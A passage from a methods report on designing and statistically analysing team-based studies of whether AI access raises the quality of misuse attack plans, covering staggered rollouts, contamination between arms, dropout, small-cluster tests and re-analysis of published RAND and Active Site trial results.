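In the growing pattern, AI never lowers a team's score and adds 1.2 points after five weeks, but the analysis gives a negative estimate of its effect. In the fading pattern, AI only helps teams get started faster, and the estimate is nearly three times the true average effect.

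The negative weights arise because the model uses teams that already have AI as a comparison for teams that have just gained it. In week 5, every team has AI. If the teams that started in week 2 are still improving because of it, the model counts their improvement as ordinary progress for that week and subtracts the same amount from the improvement of the teams that have just started.

Kenny and colleagues recommend models that let the effect vary with exposure time. The most flexible one estimates a separate effect for each number of weeks since access began. They ran simulations with 24 clusters and seven measurement times, and this model gave essentially unbiased estimates under every effect pattern they tried. The constant-effect model was severely biased whenever the effect was not immediate.

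Most of the apparent precision is lost with the flexible model. In the running example, the standard error rises from 0.19 points to about 0.32 for the average effect over the five weeks, and to about 0.55 for the effect after five weeks of access. The effect after five weeks is the closest to what a parallel-arm study measures on finished plans, and it would have to be about 1.6 points for the study to detect it reliably. The parallel-arm study can detect an effect of 1.1 points with a sixth of the judging.

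Researchers must therefore choose between these estimands in advance. *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the effect averaged over a period of exposure from the effect at one point. For attack planning, the effect at the end is usually more relevant than the average, because a group would presumably act on its finished plan.

Hussey and Hughes suggest making each step long enough for the treatment to take full effect before the next measurement. This suits a health program that runs for years, but in a six-week exercise, steps of two or three weeks would leave only two or three measurements. Hussey and Hughes found that designs with fewer steps have less power mainly because they have fewer measurement times.

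### Early access and late access

How much a team gains from AI may depend on when access starts, as well as how long it lasts. A team that gets AI in week 1 can use it to look for options, whereas a team that gets it in week 5 has already chosen one.

In the product-design experiment by Huang and colleagues, teams that had the model only for the 15-minute search stage scored 0.62 standard deviations higher than teams that had it only for the later 15-minute selection stage. The two groups used it about equally, with 14.9 and 13.8 queries per team. Teams with late access seemed to reopen decisions they had already made. They spent 29% of their selection-stage queries asking for new options, compared with 11% for teams that had the model throughout. Only 5% of the text that late-access teams submitted existed before the selection stage, compared with 71% for teams with early access.

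A six-week team would have more time to absorb late suggestions. In Huang and colleagues' theoretical model, teams keep a late option without comparing it to the others only when little time remains, so access from week 3 might not cause this problem. Still, their result is a good reason not to assume that two weeks of AI access have the same value at any point in the exercise.

A standard exposure-time model makes that assumption. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2024) shows that if the effect really depends on the calendar week, a model that averages over exposure time can give severely misleading estimates, even with the wrong sign. Modeling the effect by calendar week when it really depends on exposure time is just as dangerous. A planning exercise probably has both kinds of variation, and a schedule with four starting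 dates can't separate them well.

To study timing on its own, researchers could hold the amount of access fixed, as Huang and colleagues did. Twelve teams would have AI only in weeks 1 and 2, and another 12 only in weeks 5 and 6. If the difference were again 0.62 standard deviations, this study would have about a 30% chance of detecting it. It would also have no comparison arm without AI, so it could not measure uplift.

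### Comparing only the finished plans

In the stepped-wedge schedule above, every team has AI by week 5, so nobody writes a finished plan without it. Researchers can fix this by leaving some teams without AI for the whole exercise. For example, six teams could start using AI in week 1, six in week 3 and six in week 5, while another six never use it. At the end of week 6, the teams would have had AI for six, four, two or zero weeks, and judges would need to score only the 24 finished plans.

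*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* calls this a "vertical" comparison, meaning one between randomized groups in the same period. A "horizontal" comparison is between the same groups before and after they switch. The vertical comparison needs no model of how plans improve, since every plan is equally old. It is as precise as the design with zero to three accounts per team. Fitting a straight line gives a minimum detectable effect of 1.6 standard deviations over the full six weeks, and assumes that each extra two weeks of access adds the same amount. The estimate also combines the effect of having AI for longer with the effect of getting it earlier, which is acceptable if the decision is about a release date.

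Without such a question about timing, staggered access has little advantage here. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* describes the stepped wedge as a valid option when an organization is introducing something for its benefits and has to do so in phases. If the main purpose is to measure an effect, there is little reason to make some groups wait. A planning team loses nothing by never getting the AI, and the organizers can usually switch on 12 teams' accounts on the same morning. The design is better suited to an organization that is already rolling out a tool to its own staff and wants to learn from the rollout.

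### When members join one at a time

A real group may adopt AI gradually, with one member trying it first and the others taking it up over a few weeks as they see what it can do. Researchers can imitate this by giving team members access in different weeks. *Stepped wedge randomised controlled trials*, a systematic review, notes that researchers can randomize the starting time of individuals as well as clusters, but they rarely do.

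Gradual access captures two effects that the other designs miss and that cannot occur when all members of a team start on the same day. The first user can teach the others, so a member who gets access in week 5 may begin with good habits instead of two weeks of trial and error. The first user may also become the team's AI specialist and keep that role after the others get accounts.

The effects of how many members have AI, when they get it and which roles they hold are difficult to separate because all three change together. If each of three members can start in week 1, 3 or 5 or never, there are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, possible schedules for only 24 teams, so most schedules would have no team. Researchers would have to rely on a model in which the three effects add up, and they would not have the data to test that model properly.

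Restricting the schedules makes the study manageable but limits the questions it can answer. Suppose one member of every team starts in week 1, another in week 3 and the last in week 5, in random order, with four teams assigned to each of the six possible orders. Researchers can then compare the eight teams in which the biologist started first with the eight in which the strategist did, with a standard error of 0.45 points. But all 24 teams have the same number of accounts in any given week, so the study can't separate the effect of saturation from that of time, and it can't measure uplift without a comparison arm. If the specialist always starts first, the study also can't separate the effect of role from that of timing.

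With so few teams, it is better to treat the whole rollout as one condition. Twelve teams would get AI on a fixed, realistic schedule, perhaps with each team choosing who gets its first account, and another 12 would have no AI. This comparison would estimate the effect of letting a group adopt AI gradually over six weeks. If the comparison teams instead had full AI access from the first day, the study would estimate how much a slow start reduces performance. Researchers can still use chat logs and interviews to describe how AI spread through each team, as long as they don't present those descriptions as estimates of the effects of timing, saturation or role.

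## Keeping the arms apart for several weeks

All of these designs depend on teams having only the AI access researchers assigned them. Organizers can watch the room during a six-hour session, but over six weeks someone on a comparison team can open a chatbot at home, two teams can compare notes over lunch, the AI company can update the model, and members can quit or lose interest. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that longer, more realistic studies are more prone to these problems, while short, tightly controlled ones may not reflect how people use AI in practice.

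### Contamination and talk between teams

Contamination occurs when people in the comparison arm use AI they aren't allowed to use. One interviewee expected more cheating in these studies than in drug trials, where patients who aren't given the drug probably can't get it elsewhere. A member of a comparison team can open a chatbot in seconds, and the temptation may grow if the team is stuck in week four.

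Spillover between teams happens when an AI team passes what it has learned to a comparison team. Like contamination, it usually makes the arms more alike, so the AI looks less useful than it is and, in a misuse study, safer. AI teams can also swap tips with each other. Their scores are then correlated, and the usual standard error, which treats every team as independent, is too small.

The interviewees suggested that researchers hand out restricted laptops, block AI sites on the network and monitor what the comparison arm does. They also suggested putting the arms on different schedules or recruiting people who are unlikely to meet. After the study, researchers can offer an amnesty, in which participants admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Several interviewees also wanted researchers to give participants reasons to comply, instead of relying only on catching them.

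Recruiting teams from many places matters because colleagues in different arms may talk to each other. If 24 teams come from eight laboratories, researchers could keep that talk within one arm by assigning all teams from a laboratory to the same arm, but they would then have only eight units to randomize instead of 24.

### An eight-week trial with 153 novices

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the best public example of keeping arms apart for a long time, although its participants worked alone. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, puts the maximum at 156 hours. Only 5.2% of participants with language models and 6.6% of those without completed the main sequence of tasks.

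Participants first said whether they preferred mornings or afternoons. The researchers then randomized people within each session and put the two arms in separate spaces. This order matters because if the AI arm had taken all the mornings, the researchers could not have separated the effect of AI from that of the schedule.

Hong and colleagues supplied everyone with laptops and phones for use only during sessions, and told participants not to study the tasks at home. Tracking software recorded applications, websites and screen time. Two coordinators who knew the assignments collected the participants' samples and mixed them across arms, so the assessors could not guess who had used AI.

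At the end of the study, the researchers asked the 76 comparison participants whether they had used AI. Sixty-five said never, two said once, two said occasionally, and seven gave no data. Excluding the four who reported using AI changed none of the conclusions. The true number could be higher because people may deny breaking a rule, but these figures suggest that researchers can keep most individuals away from AI for eight weeks.

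Pay may have helped, since participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol. Zhang and colleagues also paid most of the people doing their written tasks by the hour, with no reward for good answers, and argued that this left little reason to cheat. Their platform logged every AI query made through it, but they could not rule out AI use elsewhere. Paskov and colleagues point out that rewards for performance imitate a real attacker's motivation but also tempt the comparison arm to cheat. Organizers of a team exercise who want a prize could offer one in each arm, so that comparison teams don't compete against teams with AI.

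### What the trial's records later revealed

Detailed records can also correct a study's account of its own results. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) returned to the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out why the AI had not helped more. It looked at one task in which participants had to choose materials and a method before doing the laboratory work.

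Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, and only 12 succeeded, so a lack of hands-on skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But many had requested several items, and only some of those were right. According to their notebooks, 33 people used the right materials in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used the right method. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

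Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that bad advice from the models explains part of the low uplift, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% figure is given as "up to" because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. The randomized comparison is unaffected, because 12 of 77 people still succeeded, but the explanation for the result changes, as does any prediction about newer models. A team study should keep its chat logs and dated drafts so that it can check whether bad advice affected its own results.

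### Which measures work for teams

Some of the trial's measures suit teams as they are, but others would stop teams from working as groups.

| Measure in the trial | Version for a six-week team exercise |
|---|---|
| Study laptops with AI sites blocked | The same |
| No messaging or email | A closed online workspace for each team, with its own messages, calls and documents |
| Work only during supervised sessions | About 20 four-hour sessions, if each member works 80 hours |
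| A separate space for each arm | A separate room for each team |
| Coded samples, mixed across arms | Coded plans, which judges read in mixed order |
| Exit survey | A private survey of each member |

Giving each team its own room is better than giving each arm one room. If all 12 AI teams share a room, they can swap tips, and anything peculiar to that room or its supervisor becomes part of the apparent effect of AI. Private surveys may detect breaches better with teams than with individuals, because up to three people may know about the same breach.

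The hardest choice is whether to restrict work to supervised sessions. Supervision makes it difficult to use a chatbot unnoticed, but a real group would also work in the evenings and talk whenever it liked. A reasonable compromise is to let teams work at home on study laptops and accept some contamination from personal phones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the contamination would affect the results.

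### The cost of contamination

Suppose using AI adds δ points to a team's plan in either arm. If a share *a* of the AI teams and a share *c* of the comparison teams use it, the difference between the arms will average:

measured effect = (a − c) × δ

If 90% of AI teams and 20% of comparison teams use AI, the measured effect is diluted to 70% of the full effect, so an AI that adds one point will appear to add 0.7. The number of teams needed is proportional to the inverse square of the measured effect, so the study needs about twice as many (1/0.7² ≈ 2).

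| AI teams that use AI | Comparison teams that use AI | Share of the full effect measured | Teams needed to match 24 with perfect separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 90% | 30 |
| 90% | 10% | 80% | 38 |
| 90% | 20% | 70% | 49 |
| 90% | 40% | 50% | 96 |

For a large effect, the true numbers are somewhat higher, because scores vary more in an arm that mixes users with nonusers.

At 270 person-hours per team, the 25 extra teams in the third row would take 6,750 hours. Laptops, blocking and monitoring would probably cost much less. One of the Active Site trial's organizers, writing for the evaluation group METR, put the trial's total cost at $1.9 million and said that most of such a study's costs are fixed. But the organizer also described expert teams as harder to recruit than novices, so a team study may not be able to make up for lost precision by adding teams.

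Dilution also weakens claims that a model adds little. With 24 teams and no true effect, the running example could typically rule out uplifts larger than about 0.95 points. If dilution reduces the measured effect to 70% of the full effect, the same data can rule out only uplifts larger than about 1.4 points from using the AI.

### Assigned access and actual use

The intention-to-treat effect compares teams by the arm they were assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. In the running example, it is the average score of the 12 teams assigned AI minus the average of the other 12. Every team stays in the comparison, so randomization still protects it from selection bias.

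Excluding teams that broke the rules, as some of the practitioners proposed, can make a useless AI appear to help. Suppose the AI has no effect and both arms average 4.0. In the comparison arm, the two keenest of the twelve teams score 5.5 and secretly use a chatbot. Excluding them lowers that arm's average to 3.7. The AI arm loses no teams and stays at 4.0, so the AI appears to add 0.3 points.

Hong and colleagues reported their results both ways. When they counted all 153 people, 68.8% of the AI arm and 55.3% of the comparison arm succeeded at one of the tasks (p = 0.059). When they counted only the 128 who met their attendance standard, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Only the second difference was statistically significant. The second analysis wasn't limited to people who had used AI heavily. A single recorded query or web search was enough to count as engaged, and AI use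 ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process).

Researchers who want the effect of using AI can estimate the complier effect instead. Compliers are teams that would use AI if assigned to it and would not otherwise. In the 90% and 20% example, a fifth of teams would use AI in either arm, a tenth would use it in neither, and the remaining 70% are compliers, provided no team does the opposite of what it is told. The formula is:

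complier effect = intention-to-treat effect / (a − c)

An intention-to-treat effect of 0.7 points gives a complier effect of 1.0. The division used to get the complier effect adds no information, because the uncertainty grows by the same factor. With 24 teams, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.1 to 1.5 points before the division and about −0.1 to 2.1 after it. The method also assumes that assignment affects a plan only through AI use, which is false if comparison teams become discouraged when they learn their assignment.

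### When one member breaks the rule

A team has more chances to break the rules than a person does. In the Active Site trial, four of the 69 comparison participants who answered (about 6%) admitted using AI. If members of three-person teams broke the rule independently at that rate, 16% of teams would have at least one user. If the seven people with no data had all used AI too, the figure would be 37%. Teammates probably don't act independently, because one may talk the others into it, or the fear of being reported may stop all three.

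Suppose Ana is on a comparison team assigned to work without AI, but she asks a chatbot one question in week two. Researchers can't remove the chatbot's answer's effect from the shared plan, so they have to classify the whole team. A strict rule would count the team as using AI if any member used it at all, while a looser rule would require use in most weeks.

The choice changes the complier effect. Imagine an intention-to-treat effect of 0.6 points and this pattern of use:

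| Definition of use | AI teams | Comparison teams | Complier effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member, at least once | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 0.90 |
| Any member, in most weeks | 10 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0.72 |

Ana's one question counts the same as six weeks of use under the strict definition and as no use under the looser one. If occasional use gives a team anywhere from none to all of the benefit, the estimate should lie between 0.72 and 0.90. Researchers can fix both definitions in advance and report the range, with intention-to-treat as the main result. In the AI arm, a team where one member does all the prompting still counts as using AI, since the others benefit through the shared plan.

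### People who know their arm

Participants know which arm they are in, and this may change how hard they work. AI teams may work harder because they expect to do well, or put in less effort because they expect the AI to do the work. Comparison teams may give up, or try to prove that they don't need AI. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers could treat these effects as part of realistic AI use rather than as a distortion to remove.

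That argument applies only to the AI arm, because real groups that use AI also hope it will help. No real group has just been denied AI by random assignment, so disappointment in the comparison arm is an artifact of the study and would exaggerate uplift.

Hong and colleagues found little sign of it. Average self-rated effort was 5.7 in both arms in the first week. In the last week, it was 5.4 in the arm without AI and 5.1 in the arm with it. Over the trial, however, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

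Organizers can reduce disappointment by telling recruits from the start that they are equally likely to be assigned to either arm, paying both arms the same, and promising comparison teams AI access after they hand in their plans. They can also record weekly hours in both arms. A drop in the comparison arm after the first week could be a sign that its teams are discouraged, but analysts shouldn't adjust the results for hours, because AI may save time. A study that compares two versions of a model could hide which version each team has, unless frequent refusals reveal it.

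### When the model changes

While planning an experiment, one of the practitioners noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. A company can change safety filters, hidden instructions or tools without announcing it, and such a change is more likely during a longer study. Four frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, according to METR's post, and the trial's AI arm received one new model in the final week.

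In Zhang and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection, and the researchers made it available. They found no significant impact on the results, but only 11% of participants used it, so a statistical test would probably have detected only a large difference. For most of the tests, participants worked on whichever one had the fewest completed tasks, which gave some protection because no single test fell mostly before or after a change.

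The best protection for a team study is a written guarantee from the company that the model, its filters and its tools will not change during the exercise. Staff can check this by asking the system the same harmless questions each week and looking for new refusals or changes in quality. Using a model that researchers run on their own computers is safer still.

If an update is unavoidable, the organizers should give it to every AI team on the same day, record the date and continue the exercise. The published results should name both versions. Giving the update only to teams that ask for it would leave teams in the same arm with different treatments. If teams start in waves, each wave needs equal numbers from both arms, or an update could affect one arm's schedule more than the other's. The organizers should also keep checking the comparison arm, because a search engine may add AI answers in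 week three that the original blocks don't catch.

### Members who leave and teams that dissolve

In the Active Site trial, 25 participants (16%) quit or were excluded for missing more than four sessions, 12 in the comparison arm and 13 in the AI arm. If members of three-person teams left independently at that rate, 41% of teams, or about ten of the 24, would lose at least one member. That estimate is probably too high for six weeks, because someone who missed more than four sessions could still be useful to a team.

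Before the draw, researchers need to set one rule for departures that applies to both arms. One workable rule is to replace anyone who leaves in the first week with the next person on a randomly ordered reserve list, and to leave later departures unfilled. A replacement in week four would bring fresh energy and knowledge to a team that lost someone, and staff might be tempted to find better replacements for one arm. Members should never move to another team, and shrunken teams should not merge, because each merger removes a unit from the study and may carry AI-derived knowledge across arms.

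A team has dissolved when nobody is left to hand in a plan. If one member remains and submits something, judges should score it like any other plan. Otherwise, the team stays in its assigned arm and scores 1, following the rule chosen for the running example.

That rule can produce an effect even when AI doesn't improve finished plans. Suppose every finished plan scores 4, but three comparison teams dissolve and only one AI team does. The comparison arm then averages 3.25 and the AI arm 3.75, an apparent uplift of half a point. That uplift is real if AI kept teams together by making the work easier, but an artifact if comparison teams quit because they resented not getting AI. Researchers should therefore publish the number of dissolved teams in each arm, ask departing members why they left, and have judges score each dissolved team's last saved draft as a check on the main result.

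## Analysing results from few teams

Once the judges have scored every plan, researchers must estimate how much of the difference between the arms could be due to chance. The usual statistical methods for grouped data assume dozens of groups. With six or 12 teams, these methods understate the uncertainty, so an AI that makes no difference will appear to help or hurt more often than the intended 5% of the time.

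### Why standard methods give too many false positives

Most analysts of cluster trials use one of two methods to model each person's outcome. A mixed model assumes that every team has its own random advantage or handicap and estimates how much these vary between teams. Generalized estimating equations (GEEs) estimate the average effect, then calculate a cluster-robust standard error from how far each team's results fall from the model's predictions.

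Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016), in *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, simulated 50,000 trials of a treatment with no effect for each of several trial sizes. With six clusters of five people, mixed models gave a significant result in 8.4% of trials and generalised estimating equations (GEEs) in 18.5%. Even with 70 clusters, the rates were 5.6% and 6.0%.

The 18.5% false-positive rate has two causes, and we can reproduce it by hand for three teams per arm. The first cause is the significance cut-off, which both methods usually set at 1.96 standard errors from zero. That would be right if the standard error were known exactly, but when it is estimated from only six teams, the correct cut-off is 2.78. Using 1.96 raises the false-positive rate to about 12%.

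The second cause affects only the cluster-robust standard error. This standard error is calculated from each team's distance from its arm's average, but that average comes from the same teams, so the distances are too small. With n teams per arm, the estimated variance averages (n − 1)/n of its true value, or two-thirds with three teams. Together, the two causes give a false-positive rate of 18.5%, the same as in the simulation.

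| Teams per arm | False positives from the wrong cut-off alone | False positives from both errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.2% | 18.5% |
| 4 | 9.8% | 14.1% |
| 6 | 7.8% | 10.4% |
| 12 | 6.3% | 7.4% |

For the 24 teams in the running example, the problem is modest. For a study of RAND's size, it could easily create a finding.

Ignoring the groups altogether is much worse. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* (Billot, Copas and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in 38 hospitals with 22,473 patients, in which 77.3% of one arm and 75.3% of the other received the recommended care. An analysis that allowed for differences between hospitals gave a p-value of 0.56. A simple test that treated the patients as unrelated would have given a p-value below 0.001.

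These mistakes are common in published work. Kahan and colleagues reviewed 99 cluster trials and judged 64 to be at risk of too many false positives. None of the 67 trials that used mixed models or GEEs reported a correction for having few clusters.

A re-analysis of TRIGGER, a trial of blood transfusion policies with 936 patients in six hospitals, compared different statistical methods. Every method gave the same estimate, 0.7 fewer units of blood per patient under the stricter policy, but the p-values were very different.

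| Method | Suitable for six clusters? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring hospitals | No | < 0.001 |
| GEE, uncorrected | No | 0.01 |
| Mixed model, uncorrected | No | 0.01 |
| Mixed model, corrected | Yes | 0.04 |
| Comparing hospital averages | Yes | 0.12 |
| GEE, corrected | Yes | 0.15 |

### Comparing team averages

Researchers can reduce each team's results to one number and compare the arms with an ordinary t-test. For a test that members take alone, that number is the average of the three members' scores. For a crossover, it is the difference between the scores of the team's two plans. Billot and colleagues consider this approach particularly suitable when there are very few clusters, because it needs no further correction.

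Leyrat, Morgan and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster randomised trials with a small number of clusters*, compared 12 methods in simulated trials. With four to eight clusters, a t-test on cluster averages kept the false-positive rate at 5% in every scenario if the averages were unweighted or weighted by their precision, but not if they were weighted by cluster size. When every team has three members, all the weights are equal, so the choice of weights matters only if some teams lose members. Leyrat and colleagues' clusters were much larger than planning teams and had ICCs of at most 0.05, but comparing averages also worked in Kahan and colleagues' five-person clusters, which had an ICC of 0.15.

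A t-test assumes that teams are independent and that their scores roughly follow a normal distribution. It fails if teams in the same arm share tips. Its results can also be misleading when the arms differ in both size and spread, unless researchers use the version that estimates each arm's variance separately. A few extreme scores, such as the 1s given to dissolved teams, usually make the test miss real effects.

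Researchers can still adjust for blocks and practice scores by running a regression on the 24 team scores. The three-band, four-scenario design from earlier needs five extra terms, and the practice score needs one more. Together, these six terms raise the significance cut-off only slightly, from 2.07 to 2.12 standard errors. With six teams, even one extra term raises it from 2.78 to 3.18, so a covariate is worth including only if it predicts scores well.

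### Corrected models and the wild cluster bootstrap

Researchers can still use a mixed model or GEE if they correct for the small number of teams. For mixed models, the Satterthwaite, Kenward–Roger and "between-within" methods replace the usual cut-off of 1.96 with a larger one that reflects the number of teams. For GEEs, corrections enlarge the standard error. These models are useful for individual outcomes when researchers want to adjust for each member's baseline test, but they add nothing when the outcome is a shared plan score.

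In Leyrat and colleagues' simulations, the mixed-model corrections all worked with 10 or more clusters. With four to eight, the Satterthwaite correction sometimes produced too many false positives, while the other two were so conservative that the false positive rate fell below 2% in some scenarios. In some scenarios, the software failed to produce a result for generalized estimating equations (GEE) in up to 40% of the simulated trials. None of the valid methods reached the planned 80% power with fewer than 20 clusters.

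Economists often use the wild cluster bootstrap instead. They fit the model as if AI had no effect and record how far each result falls from the prediction. For each team, they randomly either keep all of these errors as they are or flip all their signs, then add the errors back to the predictions to create an artificial dataset. Repeating this thousands of times gives the range of test statistics to expect if AI has no effect.

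The bootstrap assumes that errors above and below the prediction are equally likely, and it becomes unreliable when one arm has only two or three teams. Six teams allow only 64 patterns of sign flips, and each pattern has a mirror image that gives the same size of effect, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.03. When each team has one plan score, the bootstrap has little advantage over a t-test.

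### Randomization tests

A randomization test starts from the assumption that AI had no effect on any team. Each team would then have earned the same score in either arm, so researchers can calculate the difference between arms under every possible assignment of teams. The p-value is the share of these assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

In the earlier six-team example, the AI teams scored 4, 5 and 6 and the others scored 3, 4 and 5. There are 20 ways to choose which three teams get AI.

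| Difference between the arms | Number of draws |
|---|---|
| −1.67 | 1 |
| −1.00 | 4 |
| −0.33 | 5 |
| +0.33 | 5 |
| +1.00 | 4 |
| +1.67 | 1 |

The actual difference was 1.00, and 10 of the 20 possible draws give a difference at least that large in either direction. The p-value is therefore 0.50, compared with 0.29 from the t-test. The two p-values differ so much because there are so few possible draws.

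When the arms are the same size, every possible draw has a counterpart in which the arms are swapped, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is two divided by the number of possible draws. Matching teams in pairs reduces that number and so raises the minimum p-value.

| Teams per arm | Draws without blocking | Smallest p-value | Draws with matched pairs | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
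| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 32 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 12 | 2,704,156 | < 0.000001 | 4,096 | 0.0005 |

A study with three teams per arm can't reach significance with this test, even if every AI team beats every team without AI by five points. A study with five teams per arm can't meet the significance threshold of 0.005 in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

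A randomization test doesn't assume that scores follow a normal distribution, but it does require an accurate list of the draws that could have happened. If the researchers drew lots within blocks, the test has to reshuffle within the same blocks, and if they discarded unbalanced draws, it has to discard them too. A computer can sample 10,000 permitted draws when there are too many to list.

The test also evaluates a narrower hypothesis than a t-test does, namely that AI changed no team's score. If AI helped some teams and hurt others, a significant result might reflect a change in the spread of scores instead of the average, especially with arms of unequal size. Comparing t-statistics instead of raw differences across draws reduces this problem.

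### RAND's scores re-analyzed

Mouton and colleagues published all 12 main scores, so anyone can repeat their test. The table gives five analyses of the 0.22-point gap between the eight teams with a model and the four with only the internet.

| Analysis | p-value | 95% interval for the effect of AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| t-test, equal variances | 0.69 | −1.44 to +0.99 |
| t-test, unequal variances | 0.64 | −1.25 to +0.80 |
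| t-test on differences within scenarios | 0.59 | −1.41 to +0.97 |
| Regression with a term for each scenario | 0.65 | −1.32 to +0.87 |
| Randomization test within scenarios | 0.65 | −1.2 to +1.0 |

The unequal-variance t-test reproduces the published result, which confirms that the published test ignored the scenario blocks.

We can use the blocks by averaging the four within-scenario differences from earlier (−0.79, −0.15, −0.77 and +0.81). The average is again −0.22, but the standard error falls from 0.46 to 0.37 because differences between scenarios no longer add noise. The t-value is about −0.6. However, four differences leave only three degrees of freedom, which raises the cut-off from about 2.2 standard errors to 3.2 and makes the interval wider overall. The regression has seven degrees of freedom and a narrower interval, but it assumes AI has the same effect in every scenario.

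For the randomization test, any of the three teams in each scenario could have been the internet-only team, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, possible assignments. The gap is at least 0.22 points in either direction in 53 of them, so the p-value is 53/81, or about 0.65. Across all 81, the gap ranges from −0.98 to +1.09. The test assumes a separate draw within each scenario. The balanced layout suggests this, but Mouton and colleagues don't describe the draw in enough detail to confirm it.

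Researchers can get a confidence interval from the randomization test by repeating it for other possible effects. To test whether AI adds half a point, for example, they subtract 0.5 from every AI team's score and run the test again. The interval contains every effect the test doesn't reject, assuming the effect is the same for all teams.

RAND's failure to block therefore made little difference to its conclusion. All five intervals are consistent both with AI improving plans by 0.8 points and with AI making them more than a point worse.

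### Bayesian models

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a stated distribution of how large the effect might be, and updates it with the data. It can then give the probability that AI adds at least half a point, which a p-value can't. Researchers can also use earlier studies to set a prior for how much teams vary, so that a few scores that happen to be close together don't make the result look too certain.

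With few teams, the answer depends heavily on the prior. The table applies three normal priors to RAND's estimate of −0.22, treating its standard error of 0.46 as exact.

| Prior for the effect (points) | Updated average | 95% interval | Probability that AI adds at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average 0, standard deviation 0.5 | −0.12 | −0.78 to +0.54 | 3% |
| Average 0, standard deviation 2 | −0.21 | −1.08 to +0.66 | 6% |
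| Average 0.5, standard deviation 0.5 | +0.11 | −0.55 to +0.77 | 12% |

Given these results, someone who expected AI to help would still think it probably helped a little, while someone who expected no effect would think it slightly more likely that AI hurt than helped. A company could make its model look safer by choosing its prior after seeing the scores, so researchers should fix the prior in advance and also show the results under at least one prior that makes the model look less safe.

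### "No significant difference" is not "no effect"

A nonsignificant result can occur because the AI is useless or because the study is too imprecise to detect a useful effect. To claim that a model adds little, researchers need an equivalence test. They first set the equivalence margin, which is the smallest effect that would matter.

Researchers studying misuse are usually concerned about uplift, so they need only the upper end of the range. They calculate a one-sided 95% confidence limit and check whether it is below the margin. To show that AI neither helps nor hurts, they run the same check in both directions, which is equivalent to checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies within the margins.

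RAND's upper limit is +0.61 points with the unequal-variance test and +0.66 with the differences within scenarios. Mouton and colleagues did not set a margin in advance. With a margin of one point, they could have concluded that the 2023 models did not raise average scores by that much under the conditions of the exercise, but they could not have ruled out a half-point increase. The limit is this low partly because the AI teams happened to score worse.

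The margin should depend on the decision the study will inform, not on how small a difference the study can rule out. Researchers can check a margin by converting it into a change in the share of dangerous plans. In the earlier example with a danger line of 6, adding half a point to every score raises the share of teams above the line from 1.3% to 4.8%. Adding a full point raises it to 13%, so a company using a one-point margin could call a tenfold increase in dangerous plans negligible.

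A study that can't rule out an effect as large as its margin should report the range of effects it leaves open. RAND's result might read: "Among 12 three-person teams, access to one of two 2023 models changed plan scores by −0.22 points over seven weeks, compared with the internet alone (95% interval −1.41 to +0.97). The study cannot rule out an improvement of nearly a point." Researchers should also report the minimum detectable effect they calculated beforehand. Power calculated afterwards from the observed effect, which some report instead, only restates the p-value, since a large p-value always implies low power.

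*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends stating clearly what an uplift experiment does and doesn't have enough statistical power to show, especially when limited resources lead to a small sample.

### Several outcomes

If a study needs more than one primary outcome, the simplest protection against false positives is to divide the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). With three outcomes, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.017. In the running example, this raises the minimum detectable effect from about 1.1 to 1.3 points.

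In very small studies, the correction can make significance impossible. With four teams per arm, a randomization test can't give a p-value below 0.029, so no result could pass a threshold of 0.017.

Bonferroni is also too strict when outcomes are closely related, as the biological and operational ratings of one plan may be. A randomization test can allow for this. For each possible draw, researchers calculate a t-statistic for every outcome and keep only the largest absolute value. They then compare the absolute value of each real t-statistic with this list of maximums. Because every draw keeps a team's scores together, the correction is smaller for related outcomes than for unrelated ones.

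### Registering the analysis

The three suitable methods in the TRIGGER re-analysis gave p-values of 0.04, 0.12 and 0.15. An analyst who tried all three could have reported only the 0.04. The trial's researchers had guarded against suspicion of this by publishing a plan, *Update on the transfusion in gastrointestinal bleeding (TRIGGER) trial*, which committed them to comparing hospital averages, with each of the six hospitals weighted equally.

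The choice of analysis method affects the results of most studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research in which independent analysts re-analyzed published data using other defensible methods. They reached the same broad conclusion 74% of the time, but only 34% of their estimates closely matched the original.

For the running example, a registered plan could fit on one page. The primary outcome would be the week-six plan score, and the main analysis would be a regression of the 24 team scores on AI access, scenario, skill band and practice score. The plan would also specify the equivalence margin, the score for dissolved teams, and a randomization test as a check. The researchers should archive the program that randomly assigned the teams, and its random seed, because the randomization test has to repeat the same procedure.

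Researchers can still run other analyses if they label them as exploratory. If the registered analysis turns out to be unsuitable, the guidelines recommend documenting and justifying the change.

### Pooling small studies

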